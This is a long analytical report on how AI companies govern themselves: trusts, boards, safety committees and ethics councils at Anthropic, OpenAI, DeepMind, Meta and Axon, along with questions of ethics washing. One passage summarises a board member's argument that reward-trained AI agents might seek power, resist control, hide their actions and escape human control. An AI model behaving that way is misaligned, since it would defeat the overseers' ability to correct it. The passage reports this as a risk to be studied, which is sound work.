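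Bernanke joined in July 2026. He studied the Great Depression as an academic, led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, and won a Nobel Prize in 2022 for his research on banks. When Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment, its president, Daniela Amodei, said his judgement would help the company anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies. This resembles the case for social scientists made earlier, except that a trustee's main job is to choose directors, not to study workers.

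Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, followed in October. He helped discover that the universe's expansion is speeding up, and was Harvard's dean of science for six years. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Stubbs has also written about how to keep AI-assisted research reproducible when a model may answer the same question differently each time. Amodei praised his record of following evidence against the prevailing view in his field. That willingness is useful in someone who may have to resist a company's management, though it has little to do with astrophysics or ethics.

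Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the trustee with the clearest link to ethics, joined the Trust in January 2026 and left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer in August. A former justice of the California Supreme Court, he had served on a National Academy of Sciences committee on the social and ethical implications of computing research, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his conduct as a trustee, and the company gained an executive who understood the Trust's purpose. But the rule against trustees owning stock is meant to keep them financially independent, and it is less effective if they can move straight into senior jobs at the company. Anthropic could require a gap of a year or two, as some governments do for officials who leave to join companies they regulated.

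### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, owned 26% of OpenAI Group when the company reorganised in October 2025, but its control comes from special rights, not the size of that stake. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the Foundation appoints every member of the Group's board and can replace any of them at any time. Formally, this is a stronger power than the Trust's, which covers four of seven seats.

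In practice, the two boards have nearly the same members. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the Group's board, so if the Foundation's board voted to dismiss the Group's directors, most of its members would be removing themselves. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance and ensure that the mission and commercial success advance together. When the two conflict, however, a director who sits on both boards has to argue for the mission against a business plan that he or she may have recently approved.

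The main exception is the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which covers safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. Its chair is Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who does not vote on the Group's board. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) describes the committee as having final authority over the release of new models. The Foundation says more vaguely that the committee "provides governance" over safety and security practices. In 2024, however, OpenAI said that the committee could delay a launch until it was satisfied about safety. Such a power matters more for the medical assistant than anything the Trust's share allows, because the committee can use it on one product without replacing anybody.

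Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to the technique of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers. When he was appointed, he was a senior adviser at the US government's centre for AI standards. The Foundation says that in his government role he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations.

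His reasons for joining were unusually gloomy for a new director. In his view there is a meaningful risk that AI capabilities will accelerate rapidly and that people will permanently lose control of the result. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and says that these figures express his beliefs and do not come from a precise model. The argument has two parts:

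1. AI may soon be able to do all of AI research, perhaps within several months and perhaps only after several years. Better AI researchers would then build still better ones, and six months of this might bring more algorithmic progress than the past decade.
2. Companies train AI agents to collect as much reward as they can. This could lead the agents to seek power, resist control and hide what they have done, and recent incidents suggest that the danger is not only theoretical.

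If both are right, a company could build a superintelligent system before anyone knows how to control it. Christiano thinks that no AI company, OpenAI included, is on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined anyway because a developer can do a lot on its own by slowing down when necessary, publishing evidence about risks and working towards shared standards. He adds that joining is not an endorsement and that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour they can verify.

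That last point is important because a respected critic on the board can make a company look safer than it is. A company that had appointed him for show would also want the opposite. His seat, though, is for expertise in safety. He says nothing in his statement about who gets access to AI or who loses work to it, and a safety researcher has no special training in such questions. The later discussion of ethics and safety covers them.

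### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's board once used its strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, and the result is the best evidence of how much power directors' votes carry. In November 2023 the nonprofit had six directors: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the company's president; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On November 17, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as its chair, and he resigned from the company.

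The directors who dismissed Altman had the votes and the legal authority, but not the support of the staff. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to go. Sutskever signed their letter and said that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Within five days Altman was set to return as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed on the board and was joined by Taylor, formerly co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, an economist and former US Treasury secretary.

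Critics immediately objected that the new board consisted of three white men and that both women had gone. In December, two members of Congress, Emanuel Cleaver and Barbara Lee, wrote to the company urging it to diversify the board quickly. Others complained that people with business and political careers had replaced people who worked on the risks of AI, which seems the more important complaint for a company with OpenAI's mission. In March 2024 the board added Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Fidji Simo, then the head of the delivery company Instacart, and gave Altman back his seat. These appointments made the board somewhat more diverse but did little to restore its expertise in AI risk, since none of the three women was an AI researcher or an ethicist. Kolter joined that August. Summers, the only social scientist OpenAI had gained, has since left.

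The evidence is mixed on whether the crisis was a fight between safety and profit, as it is often described. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded that trust had broken down and that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. It also found that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Toner gave a different emphasis in a 2024 podcast, saying that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board, had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and had not told it in advance about the release of ChatGPT, which the directors learned of from Twitter.

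### One vote among seven

Suppose that the medical assistant comes before a board of seven, and that the ethicist on it wants to vote no. Four votes carry the decision. The ethicist's vote changes the result only if exactly three of the other six directors approve. If each of them approves independently with probability *p*, the chance of this is

20 × *p*³ × (1 − *p*)³,

because there are 20 ways to choose three directors out of six. When the others are evenly divided in their own minds (*p* = 0.5), the ethicist decides about 31% of votes. Boards rarely work like that, because managers do not usually bring them proposals that they expect to lose. If each director approves with probability 0.9, the ethicist decides about 1.5% of votes, or one in 69.

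The rules and the size of the body matter a good deal:

| Body and rule | One vote decides if the others approve with probability 0.5 | With probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Board of 7, four votes needed | 31% | 1.5% |
| Board of 7, five votes needed to approve | 23% | 9.8% |
| Board of 11, six votes needed | 25% | 0.15% |
| Committee of 5, three votes needed | 38% | 4.9% |

A lone dissenter has little influence on an eleven-member board such as the OpenAI Foundation's when every other member supports a proposal. Dissenters are in a much stronger position on a small committee with power over launches, or under a charter that requires five votes out of seven. A personal veto would let one person block a decision, but few companies would grant one.

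Real directors do not vote independently. They read the same papers, listen to the same chief executive and hear each other speak, so a good director can do the most by influencing how the others vote. If the ethicist votes no and says nothing, while the other six each approve with probability 0.9, the board rejects the assistant only 1.6% of the time. If the ethicist instead shows them that most of the dangerous answers go to people who have no doctor, and each director's probability of approving falls to 0.7, the board rejects the assistant about 26% of the time. The ethicist would have achieved most of this increase by presenting the same evidence at the meeting without a vote.

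To get that evidence, a director has to know what to ask for. Delaware law gives directors a right to see company records, but they can't request test results for a product they haven't heard of. If Toner's account is right, the question of releasing ChatGPT never reached OpenAI's directors, so even a unanimous objection would have made no difference. A charter can prevent this by listing decisions that management must bring to the board, such as the release of a more capable class of model, and by setting how many days beforehand the board must receive the papers.

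Kolter and Christiano have different powers on each of the three bodies. As observers on the Group's board, they can follow its business but not vote on it. On the Foundation's board, they have two of the eleven votes. On the safety committee, they are part of a smaller group with a say over launches, and an ethicist at OpenAI would probably have the most influence there too. But the committee's existing mandate is for safety and security, so an objection that the medical assistant is unfair to people without a doctor might fall outside it.

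### Guardians who choose their own successors

Anthropic's prospectus describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Protos replied that public shareholders have to take this on faith. The worry goes beyond shareholders, and applies to anyone whose job is to guard a company's mission without answering to an outsider:

1. People guard a mission reliably only if somebody else can replace them when they fail.
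2. Nobody can outvote Anthropic's founders on general stockholder matters, and its trustees choose their own successors.
3. A mission as broad as the benefit of humanity is so vague that guardians can describe almost any decision as serving it.

Conclusion: Such guardians may end up protecting their own opinions or interests, and nobody will be able to stop them.

Premise 3 is hard to answer, since public benefit law sets no weights either. Premise 2 needs a qualification, because Anthropic's 2023 account of the Trust describes "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. If the founders' 50.1% counts towards that majority, the other stockholders cannot reach it without the founders, so the provisions would make the trustees answerable partly to the people they are supposed to check.

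Defenders can challenge premise 1 by pointing to judges, who often decide better because they are hard to replace. The comparison is fair up to a point, but judges also publish their reasons, and higher courts can reverse them. Anthropic's trustees could easily adopt the practice of publishing by reporting each year what they had advised and whether the company had followed it.

A better reply is to ask who should have the power to replace board members. If ordinary shareholders elected the whole board, the directors would answer to people who mostly bought the stock to make money. Investors would gain control without patients gaining any. The criticism therefore supports outside supervision much more than it supports shareholder democracy. OpenAI has somewhat more of that supervision, because a state attorney general can act when a charity neglects its purpose. The attorneys general of California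 and Delaware spent about a year reviewing OpenAI's reorganisation and obtained commitments about how it would govern itself. But they have many other duties and cannot follow every launch.

The founders and trustees also have opposite weaknesses. Each founder kept roughly 240 million shares after the listing, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so the founders have a great deal to lose if caution slows the company down. The trustees have nothing to lose, which may also leave them without the energy for a long fight with management. Adding an ethicist to the Trust would not change this, because the existing trustees would choose the ethicist, and choosing good directors depends more on judging people than on moral philosophy. Public or worker directors, discussed earlier, would at least answer to someone other than the founders and trustees.

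### Pressure from employees and partners

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter on "amoral drift" argues that employees and technology partners can also push a company towards profit. This would be true even if every guardian were wise and honest. A company that trains frontier models needs scarce researchers and enormous amounts of computing power. Researchers can leave and partners can withhold computing power, so both have influence without a vote.

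OpenAI's crisis fits this well. Although shareholders had no power to remove the directors, the directors lost to employees who threatened to quit and a partner that offered those employees jobs. A planned sale of employees' shares was at risk, but money was probably not the only motive, since many of the staff admired Altman and the board gave them very little explanation. The episode does not prove that such pressure always wins, because a board that had prepared a successor and published its reasons might have done better.

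Anthropic has been more careful to limit its partners' voting power over its board. Strategic partners mainly hold a class of shares with no ordinary voting rights. But the company still depends on them. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Amazon and Google each hold stakes worth over $100 billion at the offer price. Employees can now sell some of their shares on the open market, so they will see how a delayed model affects their savings on the day the company announces the delay.

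On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei said Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and he argued that the money raised made this easier. The prospectus also warns investors that the mission may lead the company to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, which makes it harder for them to claim later that they were not told. Not all employees push towards profit either. More than 1,300, for example, asked for help with an international slowdown.

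A promise made on such a day is weak evidence, but the accounts support it somewhat in the short run. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the listing, and $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due within a year, so it could probably afford to hold back a model for several months. It will need rapidly growing sales to pay for the remaining commitments, which exceed $800 billion. A director who wanted to hold back a whole generation of models for two years would be asking the company to break contracts that the board has already allowed it to sign. An ethicist who hopes to influence that choice would need a vote when the board considers the contracts, and would have to recognise that buying computing power is also a decision about how fast to develop models.

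## Ethics boards and advisory councils: what makes their advice count

AI companies rarely give ethics researchers a vote on contracts or launches, but they are more willing to offer them a place on an ethics board or advisory council. A few of these bodies have changed products, while Google's 2019 council never met. Schuett and colleagues see an ethics board as an extra layer of defence that mostly supports or duplicates other people's work, and they think no single design suits every company. Most of the five design choices they describe involve the same trade-off, because people outside the company can criticise it more freely but find out less than people inside.

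### What the body is for

A company can give an ethics board any of six jobs: advising the directors on strategy, overseeing the release of models and research, helping to assess risks, reviewing how the company manages risk in general, interpreting its ethics principles, or taking reports from whistleblowers. The board's job affects when its members hear about a product. Members who review releases will see an AI medical assistant's test results, but only once it is nearly finished. Advising the directors on strategy lets them question whether to build it, though they may never see a test result. Helping with risk assessments can backfire, because other teams may check less carefully if they expect the ethics board to catch their mistakes, and a part-time board may have time only for a quick check.

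A company can also give a body enormous powers that the body has no occasion to use. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, for a reported £400 million, it agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to prevent abuse of the technology. Within weeks, Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, asked what had worried DeepMind so much that it insisted on one. Three years later the board's membership was still secret, and the Guardian asked *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* reports that a co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman, said the board was concerned with artificial general intelligence, then a problem with a 10-to-30-year outlook.

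A feature in The Economist's magazine 1843 revealed more. According to 9to5Google's summary, Google and DeepMind signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement the year before the sale. The agreement gave the ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind made, "whenever it may be created". Futurism adds that the board was controlled by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and his original team, not by Google.

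On paper, this board has more power than any other ethics body discussed here. But if Futurism is right, the arrangement mainly protected the founders from their new owner, and the public had no way to check how they used it. Outsiders have learned much more about the board's powers than about its actions. Its power also depended on someone declaring that a system was artificial general intelligence, and people still argue about what qualifies.

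DeepMind's more modest bodies had actual work to review. In February 2016 it set up a panel of nine independent experts to examine its projects with the National Health Service. Schuett and colleagues report that an internal committee later played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. An ethicist would probably have achieved more on either of these than on a board meant for technology that did not yet exist.

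### Inside or outside the company

The members of an internal ethics board are employees who know whom to ask and how the company really makes decisions, but managers can disband the board or make life difficult for anyone who objects. An external board is a separate legal entity with a contract, so its members can put the public first with less fear of the consequences. However, they depend on what the company tells them. Managers can leave things out, send papers late or hide an important result in a long document, sometimes without meaning to.

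Schuett and colleagues advise ethics boards to compare several sources of information, and expect internal auditors and outside assurance firms to be the most objective. Board members can also sit in on research meetings, which takes little effort and may let them hear about problems before anyone has written a report. They may come to like the research team too much to criticise it, but that seems a smaller risk than not knowing what the team is doing.

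Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, has the most elaborate external structure. Meta funds a purpose trust, which is set up to pursue a stated aim, and appoints its trustees. The trust funds a limited liability company (LLC), which the trustees manage. The trustees formally appoint the board's members, who work under contract with the LLC. Members therefore have no boss at Meta who can dismiss them for an unwelcome ruling.

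Meta also funds the trust several years in advance. By 2023 the Oversight Board had an annual budget of $20 million, so it could hire staff and commission research without asking Meta each time. The arrangement protects members from retaliation over a single case, but it protects them less if Meta becomes dissatisfied with the whole project, because Meta still decides whether to renew the funding when it runs out.

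### Members, time and pay

A company's directors can appoint the first members of an ethics board themselves or ask a formation committee to find them. If the company keeps choosing members, it can gradually replace those who criticize it. Schuett and colleagues therefore prefer members to choose their successors. They also want removal to require a special majority and a serious reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and they don't count disagreeing with the company as such a reason. Members of the Oversight Board serve three-year terms and can renew them twice, which gives them more security than Anthropic's trustees, who serve for one year at a time.

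Most ethics boards have between 10 and 20 members. A larger board can cover more subjects and handle more cases, but a proper discussion is easier in a smaller one. Directors may listen more to senior members, although junior people often do the work. Famous members attract publicity, which the company may want.

Members of an ethics board need time as much as expertise. Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board that met officially twice a year and kept in touch informally in between. It paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting attended, or $15,000 for someone who attended both, and covered travel expenses. The Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school, supplied staff, did research and drafted reports, so the members could do more than two meetings a year would suggest. Members of Meta's Oversight Board also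 work part-time but reportedly receive six-figure salaries.

Higher pay buys more of a person's attention but also gives them a reason to stay quiet. A professor can give up $15,000 a year without much trouble, but $150,000 is harder to give up, especially for someone who has cut back on other work to make room for the job.

OpenAI chose the members of its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI for their knowledge of mental health and child development. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes their role as advising the company, asking questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI. The council had eight members in early 2026, but OpenAI's page later listed six: two psychology researchers, a cognitive neuroscientist who studies children, a specialist in young people's use of media, a computing professor who studies mental health online, and a former paediatrician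 who had led a health foundation. Several of the six are social scientists, but none is an ethicist by training.

None of the six biographies mentions suicide prevention either, an important gap for a company facing lawsuits over users' suicides. A month after the council's launch, an opinion article in Psychiatric Times (2025) accused OpenAI of "meaningless public relations gestures toward safety". The article included advice from Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who specialises in suicide prevention, on what an ethical company would do instead. OpenAI can partly answer this complaint because it also consults a separate network of clinicians, some of whom work in crisis intervention. OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) reports that the company works with more than 260 mental health experts. But a clinician who tests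 the chatbot's answers does not necessarily get to discuss which products the company should launch.

### Binding decisions and advice

Rules about meetings can determine whether a body reaches a decision in time. If only the company can call a meeting, managers can avoid an awkward one. If the quorum (the number of members who must take part) is too high, a few absences can prevent any decision. Meta's Oversight Board decides by a majority of the members present. It must give eight weeks' notice of a meeting in person but only two days' notice of a remote one, or less in an emergency. If a company planned to launch the medical assistant in four weeks, a board with these rules would have to meet remotely to give advice before the launch.

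A contract can make an external body's decisions binding. The company could still break the contract, and the worst legal consequence would be paying damages. The contract could also let the directors override a decision if they reach at least as large a majority as the ethics board did. Suppose 9 of the ethics board's 12 members, or 75%, vote against releasing the assistant. On a board of seven directors, five votes would be only 71%, so six would have to vote for release. Two directors who agreed with the ethics board could block the release. This rule would give outside advisers influence while leaving the final decision to the directors, but few companies are likely to accept it.

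In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board that could bind a company, Meta's Oversight Board. Its decisions about whether a particular post stays up are binding, but Meta can refuse its recommendations on wider policy. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two of its members, count more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Oversight Board's own count, Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations, at least in part. That is a respectable record, but Meta may have left out the important part of a recommendation it partly adopted, and members who want their advice to be taken seriously may avoid recommending what Meta is sure to reject.

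Yoshino and Lemos think AI companies need similar bodies with three features. The members should be independent of the company and come from many countries and cultures. They should judge the company by standards that it cannot change whenever they become inconvenient, such as a charter or international human rights law. And the public should see what the members decide, why, and how the company responds. In practice this would require, among other things:

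- funding that the company cannot take back
- fixed terms that end at different times, with removal only for cause
- a duty to act, and a remit that can adapt as the technology changes
- a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public reply from the company to both

The two professional overseers measured Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust against this standard and found it almost entirely opaque. In July 2026 its governing agreement was not public, and few people understood the shareholders' power to override the Trust. The overseers also wrote that directors chosen by the Trust held a majority on Anthropic's board, although the Trust had lost that majority in May. Their complaint about opacity is probably fair, since even they missed this change.

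Yoshino and Lemos have an obvious interest in praising the model they work under, though they admit it is far from perfect. A bigger problem is that AI companies' most important decisions are rarely like decisions about posts. Whether to restore a post is a yes-or-no question, and Meta can act on the answer the same day. If the Oversight Board's budget has stayed near $20 million a year since it began taking cases in late 2020, each decision has cost roughly half a million dollars, though the money also pays for the recommendations. Nobody could review more than a tiny sample of the medical assistant's 50 million conversations a month in that way.

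An oversight body for an AI assistant would do more good by reviewing the company's limit on serious harm, which applies to every conversation, than by reviewing individual answers. But that limit is a general policy, and Meta's Oversight Board can only advise on general policies. An AI company that copied the board exactly would let outsiders make final decisions about individual answers while keeping control of the rules that produce them. It would do better to give outsiders binding power over a few large decisions named in advance, such as opening a product to children or removing a safeguard.

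### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI's well-being council has no binding power. When OpenAI announced the council, it wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". The company had already consulted several members informally about which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. Their comments changed the tone of the messages to parents.

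The council's advice on erotica was much less welcome. On October 14, 2025, hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic content for verified adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, says Altman had not warned the company's staff.

OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026. The members unanimously objected that erotic conversations could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to get access. One member cited users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot and warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told them it intended to go ahead.

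OpenAI's errors in estimating users' ages supported the concern about minors. The company estimates age from behaviour, and at one point its system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. At that rate, it would have misclassified about 12 million of the roughly 100 million under-18s who use ChatGPT each week. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, the company replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

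Altman defended the plan by writing, "We are not the elected moral police of the world." That argument deserves an answer where adults are concerned. Whether they may take the risk of dependence for themselves is a moral question, and an ethicist on the council could have helped answer it. But the argument does not apply to the 12 million, because the company agreed that they should not have access.

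OpenAI postponed the launch in early March, saying other products came first. Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely to study the long-term effects of sexual conversations and emotional attachment. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that the feature still had no launch date.

It is hard to say how much the council influenced this. The research OpenAI promised concerns one of the council's two main objections, which suggests some influence. But The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes several other pressures. Models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that engineers struggled to filter out, some employees thought the project did not fit OpenAI's mission, and some investors thought it would bring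 in too little profit to justify the risk to the company's reputation. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) mentions the staff and investors but not the council.

OpenAI kept working on the feature after the council unanimously advised against it, so the advice was not enough on its own. The council's best contribution may have been to state its objection clearly, so that it carried weight when the Wall Street Journal published it and people with more leverage also had doubts. That had some value, but it depended on someone telling the newspaper about the objection.

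### Axon's drones

Axon's ethics board had more success with its advice, at least for a few years. According to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the board's members saw their influence when Axon kept face recognition out of its products, withdrew a tool that collected data from social media, and supported laws to control licence plate readers. They knew they could only advise, and Axon sometimes rejected their advice.

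In spring 2022 Axon consulted its ethics board about a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Police would use the drones only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The members voted 8 to 4 against the trial, but also worked out what controls it would need if Axon went ahead anyway. They had begun to write a public report on the proposal.

On June 2, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a far larger plan to put Taser-armed drones in schools and other public places, alongside cameras with live video and AI surveillance. Fortune (2022) reports that a drone could ram an attacker if its Taser failed to stop them. The ethics board had warned against constant live surveillance for years. Its chair, Barry Friedman, later told The Markup (2023) that he had begged Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, not to announce the plan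 before consulting the members, which the board's operating principles required.

Nine of the 12 members resigned on June 6, saying they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". Axon halted the project. In MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022), Smith defends himself by arguing that the drones might save lives and that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety. That is a reasonable case for discussing the idea in public, but Axon could have waited a few weeks for the people it had promised to consult.

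Axon already had a written rule requiring it to consult its ethics board. Breaking the rule had no consequence, so the board's members could only protest or leave.

### Resignation as a form of power

A threat to resign works by making it expensive to ignore advice. Suppose a company expects to gain *G* from a project, a mass resignation would cost it *C* in lost trust and contracts, and it thinks the chance of one is *q*. Ignoring the advisers looks worthwhile if

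*G* > *q* × *C*.

If the project is worth $10 million and a mass resignation would cost $40 million, the company should drop the project once it thinks the chance of a mass resignation is above 25%. That chance looks smaller when advisers have already stayed after the company rejected their advice several times. Axon's board members had stayed through earlier disagreements, perhaps sensibly, and Smith may have expected them to stay through this one.

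A resignation means the threat to resign has failed, but it can still work if the company can limit the damage by changing its mind. Axon could, because it had announced the drones but not put them in schools, so stopping was fairly easy. Nine respected board members resigned on the same day over one decision that the public could easily understand, and they published their reasons. Axon also sells to police forces and cities, so it needs public trust more than a maker of office software does.

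People who leave one at a time have less effect. Miles Brundage, one of the nine who left Axon's ethics board, had led work at OpenAI on preparing for artificial general intelligence before he left the company in October 2024. Gizmodo described his departure as one of a series by people in charge of safety work there. Jan Leike had left that May, and OpenAI then dissolved the team he led. It disbanded an apparent successor team in February 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on safety were "being increasingly marginalized". Not all of these people left in protest, but each departure left the remaining staff with one fewer ally. By contrast, when more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave together in 2023, they got their chief executive back within days.

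Advisers who resign also lose their access. Axon's former board members had valued being able to see what a police supplier was still only considering making and to warn legislators and the public. Axon replaced their board with a council that gives feedback on a limited number of products "through a racial equity and ethics lens". Axon later bought a company that makes military drones, The Markup reported. Friedman and the others could criticise that purchase only as outsiders. They might have had no more influence if they had stayed, since Axon had already shown it would bypass them.

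A member can resign in protest only once, and the company can then choose a replacement who seems less likely to leave. A group of 12 could protest four times by resigning three at a time, but the company would probably find each departure easier to ignore than nine resignations at once. For ordinary disagreements, a right to publish advice is more useful, especially if the company has to reply. Members can use it every month and still resign over something worse.

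### What to settle before accepting

An invited ethicist's bargaining position is strongest before the company announces their name. Afterwards, the company already has the benefit of the name, and withdrawing attracts awkward questions. The ethicist should therefore ask for written answers to these questions first:

1. Which decisions must the company bring to the body, and how long before it acts or makes an announcement? The answer should also say what happens if the company doesn't, since Axon's rule had no penalty.
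2. Can members advise against a project altogether? OpenAI's council commented on adult mode after the company had said that it would go ahead.
3. What can members see without special permission, and which employees can they talk to alone?
4. Can members call a meeting themselves, and how quickly?
5. Which decisions bind the company? If the directors can override one, what majority do they need, and must they publish their reasons?
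6. When the company rejects advice, does it have to reply in public, and by what date?
7. Who chooses the members, and on what grounds can anyone remove them?
8. Who pays for members' time, staff and outside research, and for how many years has the company already committed the money?
9. How can the company use members' names? It should not be able to imply that they approved a product if they opposed it or never saw it.
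10. What can a member say publicly after resigning? If a confidentiality agreement prevents them from naming the decision they objected to, the company can put the departure down to a busy schedule.

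## Ethicists as employees and executives, and the charge of ethics washing

Ethicists who take a job at a company usually have less room to bargain than outside advisers, but they see far more of its products. In 2026, AI companies hired enough philosophers that the press treated it as a trend, and critics said the companies were hiring them to look respectable.

### What ethicists do inside the companies

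Amanda Askell moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2021 and leads the team responsible for Claude's constitution. Joe Carlsmith, who also works on Claude's character, joined in 2025 after seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, according to Observer. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher of cognitive science, started at Google DeepMind in May 2026 and kept a post at Cambridge. He lists his subjects as machine minds, human-AI relationships and human flourishing. Akyol (2026), in *Thinkers Into Hinkers?*, also names the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Jackson Kernion at Anthropic, and Iason Gabriel and Atoosa Kasirzadeh at DeepMind. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026) adds Adam Bales at DeepMind.

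Much of their work concerns how the model should behave and whether it could ever be conscious. Anthropic has a separate team for "model welfare", which asks whether AI systems might have interests that deserve protection. Mustafa Suleyman, now head of Microsoft AI, has warned that treating such systems as conscious could be dangerous for society.

Social scientists more often study how the products affect people. Anthropic's societal impacts team, for example, researches how people use Claude and took part in the Collective Constitutional AI experiment.

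A few technology companies also have an executive for AI ethics, which the industry usually calls "responsible AI". Salesforce created the post of chief ethical and humane use officer in 2018 and gave it to Paula Goldman. Microsoft set up an Office of Responsible AI in 2019 under Natasha Crampton, a lawyer. These executives write internal standards and order reviews of sensitive projects, which a staff philosopher could only request.

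### Writing the rules and deciding what to sell

Someone who writes the rules for a medical AI assistant can make it tell people with chest pain to go to hospital, but that does not give them a say in whether the company launches it this year or sells it to an insurer that wants fewer hospital visits.

A dispute with the US Defense Department in early 2026 shows the difference. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to let the government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. The limits Anthropic defended were terms of sale, which a company's leaders decide. Askell's team may have influenced the decision, but outsiders cannot tell.

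A philosopher who shapes a model's behavior can affect sales without having a role in them, because a model trained to refuse a task is harder to sell to a customer who wants it done. But executives can reverse that effect by ordering a different version for that customer.

### A test for ethics washing

Definitions of ethics washing differ. The Carnegie Council defines it as feigning ethical consideration to improve how others see a person or organisation. Yang and Du require both hypocrisy in the motive and falsity in the outcome. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) describes ethics becoming a reputational asset instead of a binding constraint. In *Digital ethicswashing*, Schultz, Conti and Seele (2024) count the absence of ethicists and of any substantive ethical argument or application among the signs of ethics washing.

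That last definition is awkward for 2026, because a company could partly clear itself by hiring a philosopher, which is exactly what the critics complain about. Motives are a poor guide too. Outsiders can't observe them, and sincere executives may admire their ethicists for years without ever changing a plan. A more useful definition has two parts, both of which people can check, at least in principle:

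1. The company presents an ethicist's involvement as evidence that it acts responsibly.
2. No decision would have differed without the ethicist.

A company that meets only the second condition is wasting a salary, not deceiving anyone.

The second condition is harder to judge when an ethicist never objects. Suppose an ethicist reviews 40 launches in a year and objects to four. If the company changes one of the four because of the objection, the ethicist has made a difference. If it changes none, its publicity about ethical review is misleading. If the ethicist instead supports all 40, the review has changed no decision, but the company may simply have proposed nothing objectionable. The review is still worth having if an objection would have changed a launch. The best evidence of that is the ethicist's formal powers and what happened to the last person who objected.

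"Any decision" is also a low standard, since rewording a warning label would meet it. The difference an ethicist makes should roughly match the company's claims about it, so a company that advertises its philosophers as guardians of humanity's future needs to show that they have influenced more than the wording of a label.

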